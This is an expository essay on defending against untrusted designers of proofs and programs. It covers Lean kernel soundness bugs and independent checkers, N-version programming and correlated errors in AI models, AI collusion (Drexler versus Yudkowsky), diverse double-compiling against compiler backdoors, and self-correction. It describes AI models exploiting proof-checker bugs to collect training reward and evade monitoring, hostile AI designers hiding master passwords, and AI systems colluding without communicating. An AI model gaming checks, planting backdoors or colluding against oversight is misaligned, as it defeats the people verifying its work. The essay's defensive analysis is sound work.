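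De Moura argues similarly in the postmortem that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. The defence requires current versions of both. Fixing either bug is enough to stop the proof, so a designer has to get it accepted before anyone repairs either kernel.

Independent kernels also help people find bugs. When one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them probably has a bug. A designer that exploits a bug therefore risks discovery. If four of five kernels accept a false proof, the proof still fails, and it gives the developers an example of the bug.

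Checking a proof with several kernels doesn't help if the kernels are copies of each other. The July bug also affected lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, because it handles data definitions the same way as the official kernel. Using lean4lean to check the Collatz proof again would therefore not have exposed the error. Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean* had already described lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation".

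### More kernels, including verified ones

After the July bug, Lean's developers promised to invest in more testing and more independent kernels. The number of kernels was already growing. In February, Breitner (2026) counted five checkers on the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests them. By late November, the site listed 36 entries, although some were variants of the same program.

The test results are a reason not to treat the 36 entries as independent opinions. Nine of them accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs in the Arena's tests, and six of those nine accepted the same proof.

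Lean now comes with five kernels: the official one, nanoda, lean4lean, and two verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron, whose developers have proved them correct. RockSalt's developers took the same approach with Native Client's checker. Verification can remove a whole class of bugs, whereas adding another unverified kernel only makes it less likely that every kernel has the same bug. Neither verified kernel accepted any of the Arena's invalid proofs, though each declined to process three of them.

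Even partial verification has proved useful. *Lean4Lean* reports that work on proving parts of that kernel correct exposed a soundness bug, which the developers then fixed. As with RockSalt, though, people still have to trust the compiler, the processor and the model behind the proof, which here is a description of Lean's logic.

### Whether proof assistants can withstand attack

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay from January 2026, had warned of such attacks six months earlier. It describes ACL2, a proof assistant in which users can mark code as trusted and then prove that 1 + 1 = 3. Agda, another proof assistant, keeps a public list of ways to prove a falsehood. At the time, 74 were closed and nine were open.

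A reader replied that Lean's weakness came from a lack of effort, not from any fundamental difficulty. This reader thought the main problem was that Lean files could run programs. The kernel itself had no known holes.

Comparator's sandbox now handles the first problem, but the statement about the kernel soon became outdated. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists five soundness bugs that the developers had fixed, including Kumar's and Hulin's. Two of the five could get past comparator if the user relied only on the official kernel.

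Still, the evidence mostly favours the reader's view that this is an engineering problem. De Moura attributes the July bug to a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Once developers fix a kernel, anyone can use it to recheck old proofs, including those the faulty version accepted. There is no similar way to remove a blind spot from every human reviewer at once. But rechecking comes too late if a program with a false safety proof has already caused damage.

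The kernel could also be simpler. Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the false proof in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. But some proof assistants leave much less for the kernel to do. HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines long because HOL Light builds complicated definitions outside the kernel from simpler steps. Lean's developers put more in the kernel partly because Lean users want to run the functions they reason about. Paulson is in effect asking for a constraint on the checker's form.

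Von Hippel and a colleague named Thomas, who reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, have made a $256 bet. Von Hippel wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers need 48 hours or more to find the flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem.

Von Hippel is mainly concerned about how companies train AI models. Lean is attractive for training because it can check a model's proofs automatically. But a company that rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its proof also rewards it for exploiting any bug in the checker. A model that learned to get past both the kernel and the company's monitoring could probably fool many people too. OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and von Hippel notes that it is unclear whether its researchers found all of them by looking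 for them or found some by catching models cheating.

Thomas also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will spot a false proof quickly. Comparator's exported file can't run anything, so they can safely examine it in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel will probably look odd in at least one of them. For example, when someone writes the Collatz proof's faulty definition as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

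This argument is strongest for proofs that experts want to read. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture is certain to attract them, but nobody will spend two days on a routine proof that a file parser never crashes. Thomas also worries about small tricks inside very large proofs. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), and reading them at 400 lines an hour would take 32,500 hours. For most AI-written proofs about software, people will therefore have to rely on the kernels.

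### What the stricter checks cost

Running several kernels takes little computing, even on a demanding test such as Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, which has 5.9 GB of exported proofs. On the Arena's standardised measure, the official kernel checks Mathlib in 33.7 minutes of processor time, con-ron in 9.6 and lean4lean in 40.3. Running all five bundled kernels would take just under two hours, about three and a half times as long as the official one alone.

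The sandbox and the challenge file take more human effort. Someone has to write the challenge in a trusted environment and check that everything it imports is trustworthy. The sandbox must also be secure, because a program that escapes could interfere with every later check. Thomas suggests using a formally verified sandbox, but comparator didn't have one at the time of the bet.

Requiring every kernel to approve a proof can also exclude valid proofs. The two verified kernels each declined six of the Arena's 150 valid tests. One was the collection of proofs for Cedar, Amazon's language for writing access rules. A designer whose proof they decline has to rewrite it or persuade the user to accept approval from fewer kernels.

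Another drawback is that banning *native evaluation* removes a shortcut for long calculations. Normally the kernel works through a calculation under the rules of the logic, which can be very slow. With native evaluation, Lean compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and adds the answer as an axiom. This is much faster, but it makes the compiler part of the trusted base. Independent kernels also can't check the answer, because they don't have Lean's compiler.

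Trail of Bits showed the danger in September 2026 with a few lines that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Its researchers were using GPT-5.6 to test a method of code review when they found an operation on text for which the compiled code and Lean's logic gave different answers. That contradiction could be used to prove any statement. The kernel had no bug this time, and listing the proof's axioms revealed an extra one. Comparator rejects such a proof unless the user has permitted that axiom.

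Some mathematicians use native evaluation for good reasons. The formal proof in *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) relies on 25 checking programs that run outside the kernel. The kernel has verified that a result of "true" from each program implies the mathematical statement, but readers still have to trust Lean's compiler to run the programs correctly. Under a ban on native evaluation, someone would have to make all 25 calculations practical inside the kernel or find a proof that doesn't need them.

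## Independent versions of one program

A second proof checker helps only if it rejects false proofs that the first one accepts. Likewise, a second version of an ordinary program helps only if it works on inputs where the first one fails. In *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. Every version runs on every input, and a small program called a voter outputs the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

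By the mid-1980s engineers were relying on separately written programs to fail independently. Two such programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed. But nobody had properly tested whether separately written programs do fail independently.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran that test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program reads up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and evaluates 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false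 values, including intermediate results.

The students could consult textbooks but not each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

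Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail on about 126 inputs. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, whereas 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

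Some pairs were far worse than average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all 323. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably not have shared any.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when a program compares numbers to only a few digits, because the cosine barely changes when the angle is near zero. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0° and forgot that 180° also makes a straight line.

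### The critics and the 1990 reply

Avizienis and three former students objected that this was not really N-version programming. They called the programming casual, the 200 tests too few, the problem too small and the rules against communication too loose. They also cited their own study at UCLA, in which six teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of faults was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Two programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input if it sends both down a rarely used path. In their own experiment, seemingly unrelated mistakes had often made programs fail together in this way.

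Knight and Leveson also pointed to a NASA experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities. Its development method was close to UCLA's and its team included one of the critics, John Kelly, but it reached the same conclusion as theirs. Knight and Leveson had isolated their programmers under the same rules as UCLA, and their two groups were 3,000 miles apart. Even so, faults in a program by an Irvine programmer with more than ten years' experience caused failures that coincided with those in a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

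Another objection came from Mark Joseph, one of the former students, who argued that the system gives a wrong result only if a majority of the versions make the same error, because otherwise the voter detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no answer has also failed. That is surely right for an aircraft in flight. But for a login program, refusing everyone for a minute is much better than admitting an intruder, so Joseph's distinction matters when the worry is a concealed function.

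Voting reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single version failed on average on 7 inputs in 10,000, and a group of three on 4 in 100,000. If the versions had failed independently, the group's rate would have been about one in a million. Knight and Leveson warned against claiming extreme reliability based only on an assumption of independence. American regulators want critical aircraft systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

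### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee had published a model in 1985 that explains how programmers can work in complete isolation and still fail together. Let *t* be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. It is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability *t*². Averaging over all inputs gives

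E[*t*²] = E[*t*]² + Var(*t*).

The first term on the right is the square of the average failure rate, which is how often both versions would fail if they failed independently. The second term measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose *t* is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. The true figure is 0.5² × 1%, or 0.25%, which is a hundred times higher.

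A third version doesn't help in this example. On a hard input, at least two of three versions fail with probability 3*t*² − 2*t*³, which is again 0.5. If *t* were 0.1 on the hard inputs, voting would cut the failure rate on them from 10% to 2.8%. If *t* were 0.9, voting would raise it from 90% to 97.2%. Adding versions makes the vote more likely to match what most programmers' versions would output, even on inputs where most of them would be wrong.

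Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions written by different methods. A covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If versions written by one method fail only on a certain 1% of inputs, and versions written by the other fail only on a different 1%, then a pair with one version from each method never fails together, which is better than independence. So it helps to find developers who have trouble with different things.

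### Whether AI models make different mistakes

AI models can easily write extra versions, but different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

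Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a more careful measure. Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so simple agreement exaggerates how similar they are. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable, even when the models came from different developers.

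When models' errors are correlated, extra opinions soon add little information. If *k* models' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and measured φ at 0.391. The nine votes therefore carried about as much information as 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. However, the questions were often ambiguous, and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

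A majority vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows that shared errors leave a minimum error rate that adding voters cannot remove. Eckhardt and Lee's model also has a minimum error rate, because a very large group always fails on inputs where *t* is above 0.5.

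Tests with programs support these results, which come from questions and judgements. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with 69 combinations of AI agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 screening tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs. But on 429 inputs at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 inputs expected if failures were independent.

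Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a given circle, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, although a circle of radius 5 covers them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by several companies' agents.

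Ron and colleagues recommend voting anyway. The average number of failures across all 17,296 possible groups of three was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. That comparison overstates the benefit of voting, because one program had 10,469 failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. Better screening of the programs might have reduced failures by about as much as voting did.

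*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five versions raised reliability from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. When one model wrote all five, that share fell to 24%. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures, the opposite of what Kim and Goel found on quiz questions. Many of the 12 models were small or old, so it is unclear which trend holds when the best current models write code.

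### When a designer hides something

All of these experiments measured accidental faults. Suppose three designers each write the login program, and one of them hides a master password in it. When someone types that password, one version accepts it and two reject it, so the voter rejects it and can record the disagreement. To get in, the hostile designer needs a second version that accepts the same password. If two hostile designers each choose eight lowercase letters at random, the chance that their passwords match is 1 in 209 billion.

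Independent versions of a program can work better against concealed functions than against mistakes. A hard geometry problem leads honest programmers to the same error. Two versions of a login page, however, will accept the same secret password only if their programmers coordinated or the versions share an origin. For example, one AI model may have written both, or both may use a library that the attacker controls.

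A hostile designer working alone can still exploit other people's mistakes. Suppose two honest versions each have a 50% chance of making the circle mistake on a hard input. If the hostile designer makes it on purpose, the wrong answer wins whenever at least one honest version is also wrong, which happens 75% of the time. Afterwards, the deliberate fault looks like a common programming mistake.

The voter also checks only outputs. Every version of the login program has to read the passwords, so three versions give three designers a chance to leak them. Each version would need the kind of isolation that seL4 provides.

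Engineers can make collusion harder by requiring every version to agree, as comparator does with its kernels, but then a single faulty or hostile version can block any result by disagreeing.

### Whether AI systems would collude

Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people can prevent collusion even among AI systems far more capable than humans. Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and all know that these conditions hold, especially if the scheme can succeed when some of them refuse to join. Drexler therefore recommends using many systems with different histories and conflicting objectives, restricting what they can tell each other, giving each one a single decision with no memory of earlier ones, and ensuring that one defector can ruin the scheme.

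Drexler thinks engineers have ordinary reasons to do most of this, since competing proposals and varied critics improve the answers. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay that adapts the argument, describes an organisation in which some AI systems propose plans, others look for problems in them, and people choose which plan to carry out.

Yudkowsky objected that if twenty systems are much smarter than people and would all gain by cooperating with each other, it is arrogant to expect that people can stop them. The systems might not need to exchange messages. Each could simulate a range of systems that the others might be, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. People could not join such a pact, because they can't predict the AI systems well enough.

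Drexler did not accept this as an argument against the proposal, which needs only one arrangement that works. He thought that ruling out every arrangement would take something like a theorem. Yudkowsky agreed that no one was likely to prove this and that some sets of superintelligences would betray each other, but doubted that current training methods could produce such a set. He also allowed that people might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but asked what those systems could do to stop someone else from building stronger ones. Drexler answered that systems with limited tasks could still do outstanding engineering and planning, enough to build defences in advance.

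Others suggested assigning some of the systems to expose the rest. Yudkowsky replied that two systems can gain from a deal unless their goals are exact opposites, and that nobody knows how to train goals that precisely. One commenter found Drexler persuasive about large, carefully arranged groups but still expected two unconstrained debaters to collude as they became more capable.

For the login program, the dispute depends on whether separate designers could settle on one password without communicating. They might, if each derived it by an obvious rule from something they had all seen, such as the specification. Writing a separate specification for each designer would remove one such source. Copies of one model would be likely to choose the same rule. Different models would be less likely to, although research on shared errors suggests that buying from several companies provides less of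 the diversity Drexler describes than it seems to. But models that make the same mistakes do not necessarily have the same goals, and neither Ron and colleagues nor Nogueira and colleagues asked their models to hide anything.

The threat of discovery may also be a weak deterrent. If a designer guesses wrongly about its partners, the password it inserted does nothing, and the voter detects no disagreement until someone types it. Drexler's approach looks strongest in tasks with only one correct output, because the colluders must then all produce the same wrong one.

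### What several versions cost

Knight and Leveson's students averaged about 48 hours each on their programs, or almost 1,300 hours for all 27. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that *N* versions used to cost about *N* times as much as one, and that language models have greatly reduced that expense. Running every version still takes several times as much computing as running one, and the voter has to wait for enough of them to finish.

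Comparing the outputs is difficult. In an earlier experiment with the missile problem, versions that did the same calculation in a different order rounded slightly differently, which looked like failures. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every student the same function for comparing numbers to limited precision. Ron and colleagues gave it to their AI agents too, and some programs failed because they measured an angle the other way round. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes gave different answers with that function. The voter and any shared function are also part of the trusted base.

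Engineers who want to compare more of the versions' results have to specify more of the design. UCLA's teams had to write programs that output intermediate results as well as final ones, so their specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms. A recovery procedure copied internal values from healthy versions into failed ones, so the teams couldn't use variables that the specification didn't mention. Knight and Leveson argued that the designs had become practically identical, which defeats the purpose of writing several.

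Voting fails when honest designs can differ. Nogueira and colleagues had to drop six problems because they had more than one valid answer. Three route planners might return three different, equally short routes, leaving the voter without a majority. A tie-breaking rule, such as taking the route whose street names come first in the alphabet, would solve that but would also rule out good answers. No such rule exists for a research plan. Honest designers would disagree about almost everything in it, so disagreement would not be a sign of concealment.

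The system can combine some outputs that it can't vote on. The session numbers in the login example should be unpredictable, so three honest versions would produce different ones and a vote would fail. The system could add the three numbers and keep a fixed number of final digits. If each version generates its number without access to the others, the result is unpredictable as long as at least one number is truly random. Machine code can't be combined this way, and a voter can't compare it directly either, because two honest compilers usually turn the same source code into different instructions.

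## Rebuilding a compiler with a second compiler

A second round of compiling can remove the differences between two honest compilers' output. *Diverse double-compiling* uses this fact to check a compiler for concealed functions that nobody could find by reading its source code.

### A function that is in no source file

Developers often write a compiler in the language that it compiles, and use an existing copy to turn the next version's source into machine code. In 1974, Paul Karger and Roger Schell pointed out in a security review of the Multics operating system that a concealed function could survive this process indefinitely. Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, made the problem famous. (Ken Thompson co-created Unix, and is not the Adrian Thompson who evolved the circuit.)

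In Ken Thompson's example, a compiler adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. It also adds the code that does this whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The source code of both programs is clean, but recompiling everything from it doesn't help, because the compromised compiler does the recompiling.

Ken Thompson tried this attack on another group at Bell Labs. A bug made the compromised compiler one byte longer each time the group recompiled it. The group noticed and experimented until the hidden function stopped working, but may never have realised what it was. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives this account and also describes a simpler attack from 2015, in which developers downloaded a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools that put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps without changing their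 source code.

### Compiling twice

Henry Spencer outlined a defence in a few sentences in 1998. David Wheeler worked it out in a 2005 paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, and a 2009 doctoral thesis, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

Suppose a supplier delivers compiler A with its source code, and says that A is the result of compiling that source with an earlier copy of A. Someone who wants to check this needs a second compiler, T, from somewhere else. The check has three steps:

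1. Compile A's source with T. Call the result B.
2. Use B to compile A's source again. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B will look nothing like A, because T generated its instructions. B may be larger and slower, or even run on another kind of processor. But if T works correctly, B behaves as A's source prescribes, and so does A if it was compiled faithfully from that source. The two should then give the same output for the same input. A faithfully compiled A reproduces itself when it compiles its own source, so B should also produce A when it compiles that source.

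If A contains a concealed function, C will differ from A. The function isn't in the source, and there is no reason to expect T or B to add it. A never runs during these steps, so it can't interfere.

The 2005 version worked only for compilers that had compiled themselves. The thesis also covers a compiler that a different "parent" compiler produced. In that case, T compiles the parent's source in the first step.

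### What the comparison depends on

The parent compiler must be *deterministic*, meaning that it produces the same bytes whenever it compiles the same source with the same settings. If it writes the current time into its output, for example, even an uncompromised A will fail to match. Wheeler therefore recommends first repeating the process that supposedly produced A. If that doesn't reproduce A, the supplier's records are incomplete or something varies between runs. A compromised compiler can also pass this test.

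T must also interpret the source in the same way, including any nonstandard language features. The trusted base also includes the program that compares the files, the computers that run the check, and the way of obtaining A. A compromised operating system could present a clean copy of A for inspection and run a different one. Wheeler suggests shutting the system down and reading its storage from another machine. The check can also cover the operating system if people have its source and treat it as part of the "compiler".

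### Why the second compiler can be slow, buggy or compromised

T has to compile only one program, so it can be slow and can lack most features of a commercial compiler.

Bugs in T mostly cause false alarms. If T compiles A's source incorrectly, B will probably misbehave, so C won't match. A bug could hide A's concealed function only by reproducing it, and a function that recognises particular programs and copies itself into new compilers doesn't arise by accident. The shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson found are therefore less of a problem here. Both compilers could still make the same ordinary mistake on A's source, and the comparison would not reveal it.

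T can even contain a concealed function of its own, as long as that function doesn't affect this check. To produce a false match, T would have to make B add a concealed function identical to A's, bit for bit. An attacker must therefore tamper with every compiler that the defender might choose, and the defender can choose after the attack.

Suppose ten compilers could serve as T, and an attacker has planted the matching function in four of them. A check with one randomly chosen compiler will miss the attack 40% of the time. If the defender repeats the check with three different randomly chosen compilers, all three checks will miss it only 3.3% of the time. A defender who instead used T for all compiling would lose this advantage, because the attacker would need to compromise only T.

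### Wheeler's trials

Wheeler first tested the method on the Tiny C Compiler (TCC), with the widely used GNU compiler, GCC, as T. The files didn't match, and tracing the differences to two bugs in TCC took much effort. One bug made TCC use six-byte instructions where three-byte ones would have worked. The other affected the number 0.0, which TCC stored in 12 bytes but set only the first ten, so the last two held whatever was already in memory. After Wheeler worked around both bugs, the files were identical.

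The thesis also tests a deliberately corrupted compiler. Wolfgang Goerigk had written two small Lisp compilers, one clean and one that changed a login program. The corrupted compiler handled an ordinary program correctly and could reproduce itself from the clean source, so it passed the preliminary test. Diverse double-compiling reproduced the clean compiler exactly and showed that the corrupted one was different. The extra code compared its input with the login program, which made its purpose obvious. This is direct evidence that Wheeler's check can work against deliberate hiding, although Goerigk had not designed the corrupted compiler to defeat it.

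Wheeler used GCC to test the method at scale. He and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, first tried to reproduce the copy of GCC in Fedora Linux, but Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it was made. Wheeler then built a copy of GCC 3.0.4 for the experiment and used Intel's compiler as T. Intel's compiler had rejected three newer versions of GCC.

The files again differed at first. GCC stored the name of the folder in which Wheeler built it, so both builds had to use the same name. A harder problem was that GCC's build scripts, contrary to the documentation, reused a library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it. The finished compiler was therefore a mixture of two compilers' output. Once Wheeler had corrected the scripts, every file matched. The trial didn't cover the separate programs that GCC uses to assemble and link its output, or any copy of GCC already in use.

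### What the proof establishes

Wheeler also proved three theorems with an automatic theorem prover, and a separate program checked the proofs. The central theorem is that if C equals A and the assumptions hold, then A does exactly what its source specifies. The second shows that an uncorrupted A will always equal C under normal conditions, so a mismatch means that at least one assumption is false. The third derives one of the second theorem's assumptions from facts about the compiler that built A's parent.

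No theorem can show that the copy of T someone actually uses lacks the matching function. Wheeler compares a successful check to legal proof, which gets stronger with more independent evidence.

A match also doesn't show that the source is harmless. If A's source openly includes code that adds a master password to login programs, C will include that code too and still match. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which after a 2016 update quietly added usage-tracking calls to the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling wouldn't normally detect this. Someone still has to read the source, and may miss things, but no longer has to read the machine code as well.

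The check covers only one version of the compiler. An attacker could put a concealed function into the source of one release and remove it from the next, once the compiled program can copy the function into new versions. Reviewers who read only the later source would not find it. Wheeler therefore advises repeating the check for every release before anyone uses that release to compile.

### Reproducible builds

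The check doesn't slow down the compiler and takes little extra computing. Most of the effort goes into making builds repeatable and explaining mismatches.

Much of that work now happens for other reasons. A *reproducible build* is one that anybody can repeat to get exactly the same machine code. *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software* (Cascadian, 2026) lists the usual obstacles, including timestamps, details of the user and computer, and randomness. GCC and Clang, another major compiler, now support a setting that replaces the current time with a fixed one.

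Reproducible builds can expose a supplier, or an intruder on the supplier's computers, who alters a program while building it. On their own, they don't expose a compromised compiler, because everyone who uses that compiler gets the same compromised result.

People have combined the two methods. GNU Mes is a small C compiler for rebuilding other software from source. Its developers compiled it on three versions of Linux with three major versions of GCC, and got identical files. Wheeler welcomes this but notes that the systems shared many components. A concealed function that had spread through all three versions of GCC could still have escaped detection. The developers later repeated the test with TCC.

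### Starting from almost nothing

GNU Mes is part of *bootstrappable builds*, an effort to avoid relying on any large piece of machine code that people can't inspect. Builders start with a tiny program, or *seed*, and use it to build a slightly more capable tool from readable source. They repeat this with each new tool until they have a full compiler.

A June discussion in GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) describes a chain of tools called shpack that starts with a few hundred bytes of machine code and ends with GCC 4.7. One user reported that it ran in just under two minutes. A person could check the machine code byte by byte, but would still need to trust the processor and read the source of every later tool.

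*A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (Huberdeau, 2026) starts instead from a shell, the program that runs typed commands on most Unix-like systems. The paper presents pnut, a C compiler that can run as a readable shell script and can build itself and then TCC. A shell is far too large to check by hand, but several exist, including bash, ksh, dash and zsh. Someone can run the same script in each and compare the results, so an attacker would have to compromise all of them in the same way. NLnet's *Pnut* adds that this route needs fewer steps and no separate seed for each type of computer.

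### Compilers written by AI

Finding a suitable T used to be a serious obstacle, because writing a compiler took too much work just to run a check. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 Claude agents wrote one in two weeks in early 2026, for just under $20,000. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of Rust and can compile the Linux kernel.

It has many faults, but most matter less in a T than in everyday use. Its output runs more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisation turned off. Regehr (2026) reports that it miscompiled 14 of 101 randomly generated programs in one set of tests and 5 of 101 in another. Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found that it handled correct programs well but was very poor at detecting incorrect ones. Poor error detection is a minor drawback when the source already compiles elsewhere. The miscompilations could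 create a lot of work, though, because someone would have to trace every false alarm.

At this price, a defender could commission a new compiler for a single check and keep it secret. Wheeler recommended secret compilers because attackers can't prepare for a compiler they don't know exists.

This advantage disappears if the same AI wrote the compiler under test. An outsider would find it very hard to reproduce A's concealed function exactly, but the AI that wrote A already knows it. An AI that writes T on request can also take A into account, whereas Wheeler's attacker has to prepare T before knowing which compiler the defender will choose. Asking the AI to use a different design or programming language for T wouldn't help, because T only has to affect B in the right way.

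Carlini's compiler isn't fully independent of GCC either. The agents had no internet access, but they used GCC as a reference to find errors in their own compiler. The demonstration also relied on GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Anyone using Carlini's compiler to check GCC would need to replace those tools.

A compiler from before the AI existed is a better choice for checking the AI's work. It can't contain a function designed to match the AI's unless someone has since tampered with the copy, so Wheeler prefers protected original disks to downloads. But old compilers often can't handle new code. For example, GCC's developers switched from C to C++ with version 4.8, so anyone starting with an old C compiler must build an earlier version of GCC before building a current one. Requiring AI-written compilers to use only long-established language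 features would avoid this problem, but would be somewhat less convenient for the author.

AI has also begun to write parts of the chains that start from tiny seeds. In the GNU Guix logs for May 2026, a developer called siraben describes using OpenAI's Codex to write a C compiler in a dialect of Haskell. The new compiler built TCC, and the chain continued from there to GCC 15. The developer planned to simplify and audit the source.

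The older route through GNU Mes allows a check that doesn't depend on this audit. Someone could build the same version of TCC by both routes, have each copy recompile TCC's source, and compare the results. If they match, the AI-written compiler has added nothing to TCC unless the older route added the same thing.

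## Repairing a program without finding what is hidden in it

Wheeler's check can show that a compiler contains something extra, but someone then has to find a clean compiler. Trusted editing is instead meant to make the untrusted designer's own work safe to use.

Some editors, such as a programmer who rewrites suspicious lines of code, have to understand the artifact. Others apply a mechanical rule whether or not the artifact contains anything harmful. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) compares applying such a rule to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Because a mechanical rule doesn't rely on anyone noticing the concealed function, it can work even if the designer is far more capable than the editor.

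### Asking for the answer indirectly

In a 1993 paper, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get correct answers from a program that is wrong on some unknown inputs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains their method, called self-correction.

Suppose a program *P* should compute *f*(*x*) = *ax* mod *p*, the remainder when *ax* is divided by *p*. *P* is secretly wrong on 1% of the inputs from 0 to *p* − 1, and its designer chose which ones. Running *P* on *x* is risky because *x* may be one of them. The user instead picks a random number *r* in the same range and computes

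*P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r*),

with all the arithmetic done mod *p*. If both answers from *P* are right, the result is *a*(*x* + *r*) − *ar*, which equals *ax*.

For example, let *a* be 7, *p* be 101 and *x* be 20, so the correct answer is 39. Suppose *P* returns 0 for the input 20 and is right everywhere else. If *r* is 50, the user runs *P* on 70 and on 50, gets 86 and 47, and subtracts to find 39. *P* never receives the input 20.

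Since *r* is random, *r* and *x* + *r* are each equally likely to be any number in the range. Each answer therefore has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2%. The user makes five tries with new random numbers and takes the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only if at least three tries go wrong, which happens at most about 0.008% of the time. With 11 tries, the limit is about 1 in 37 million.

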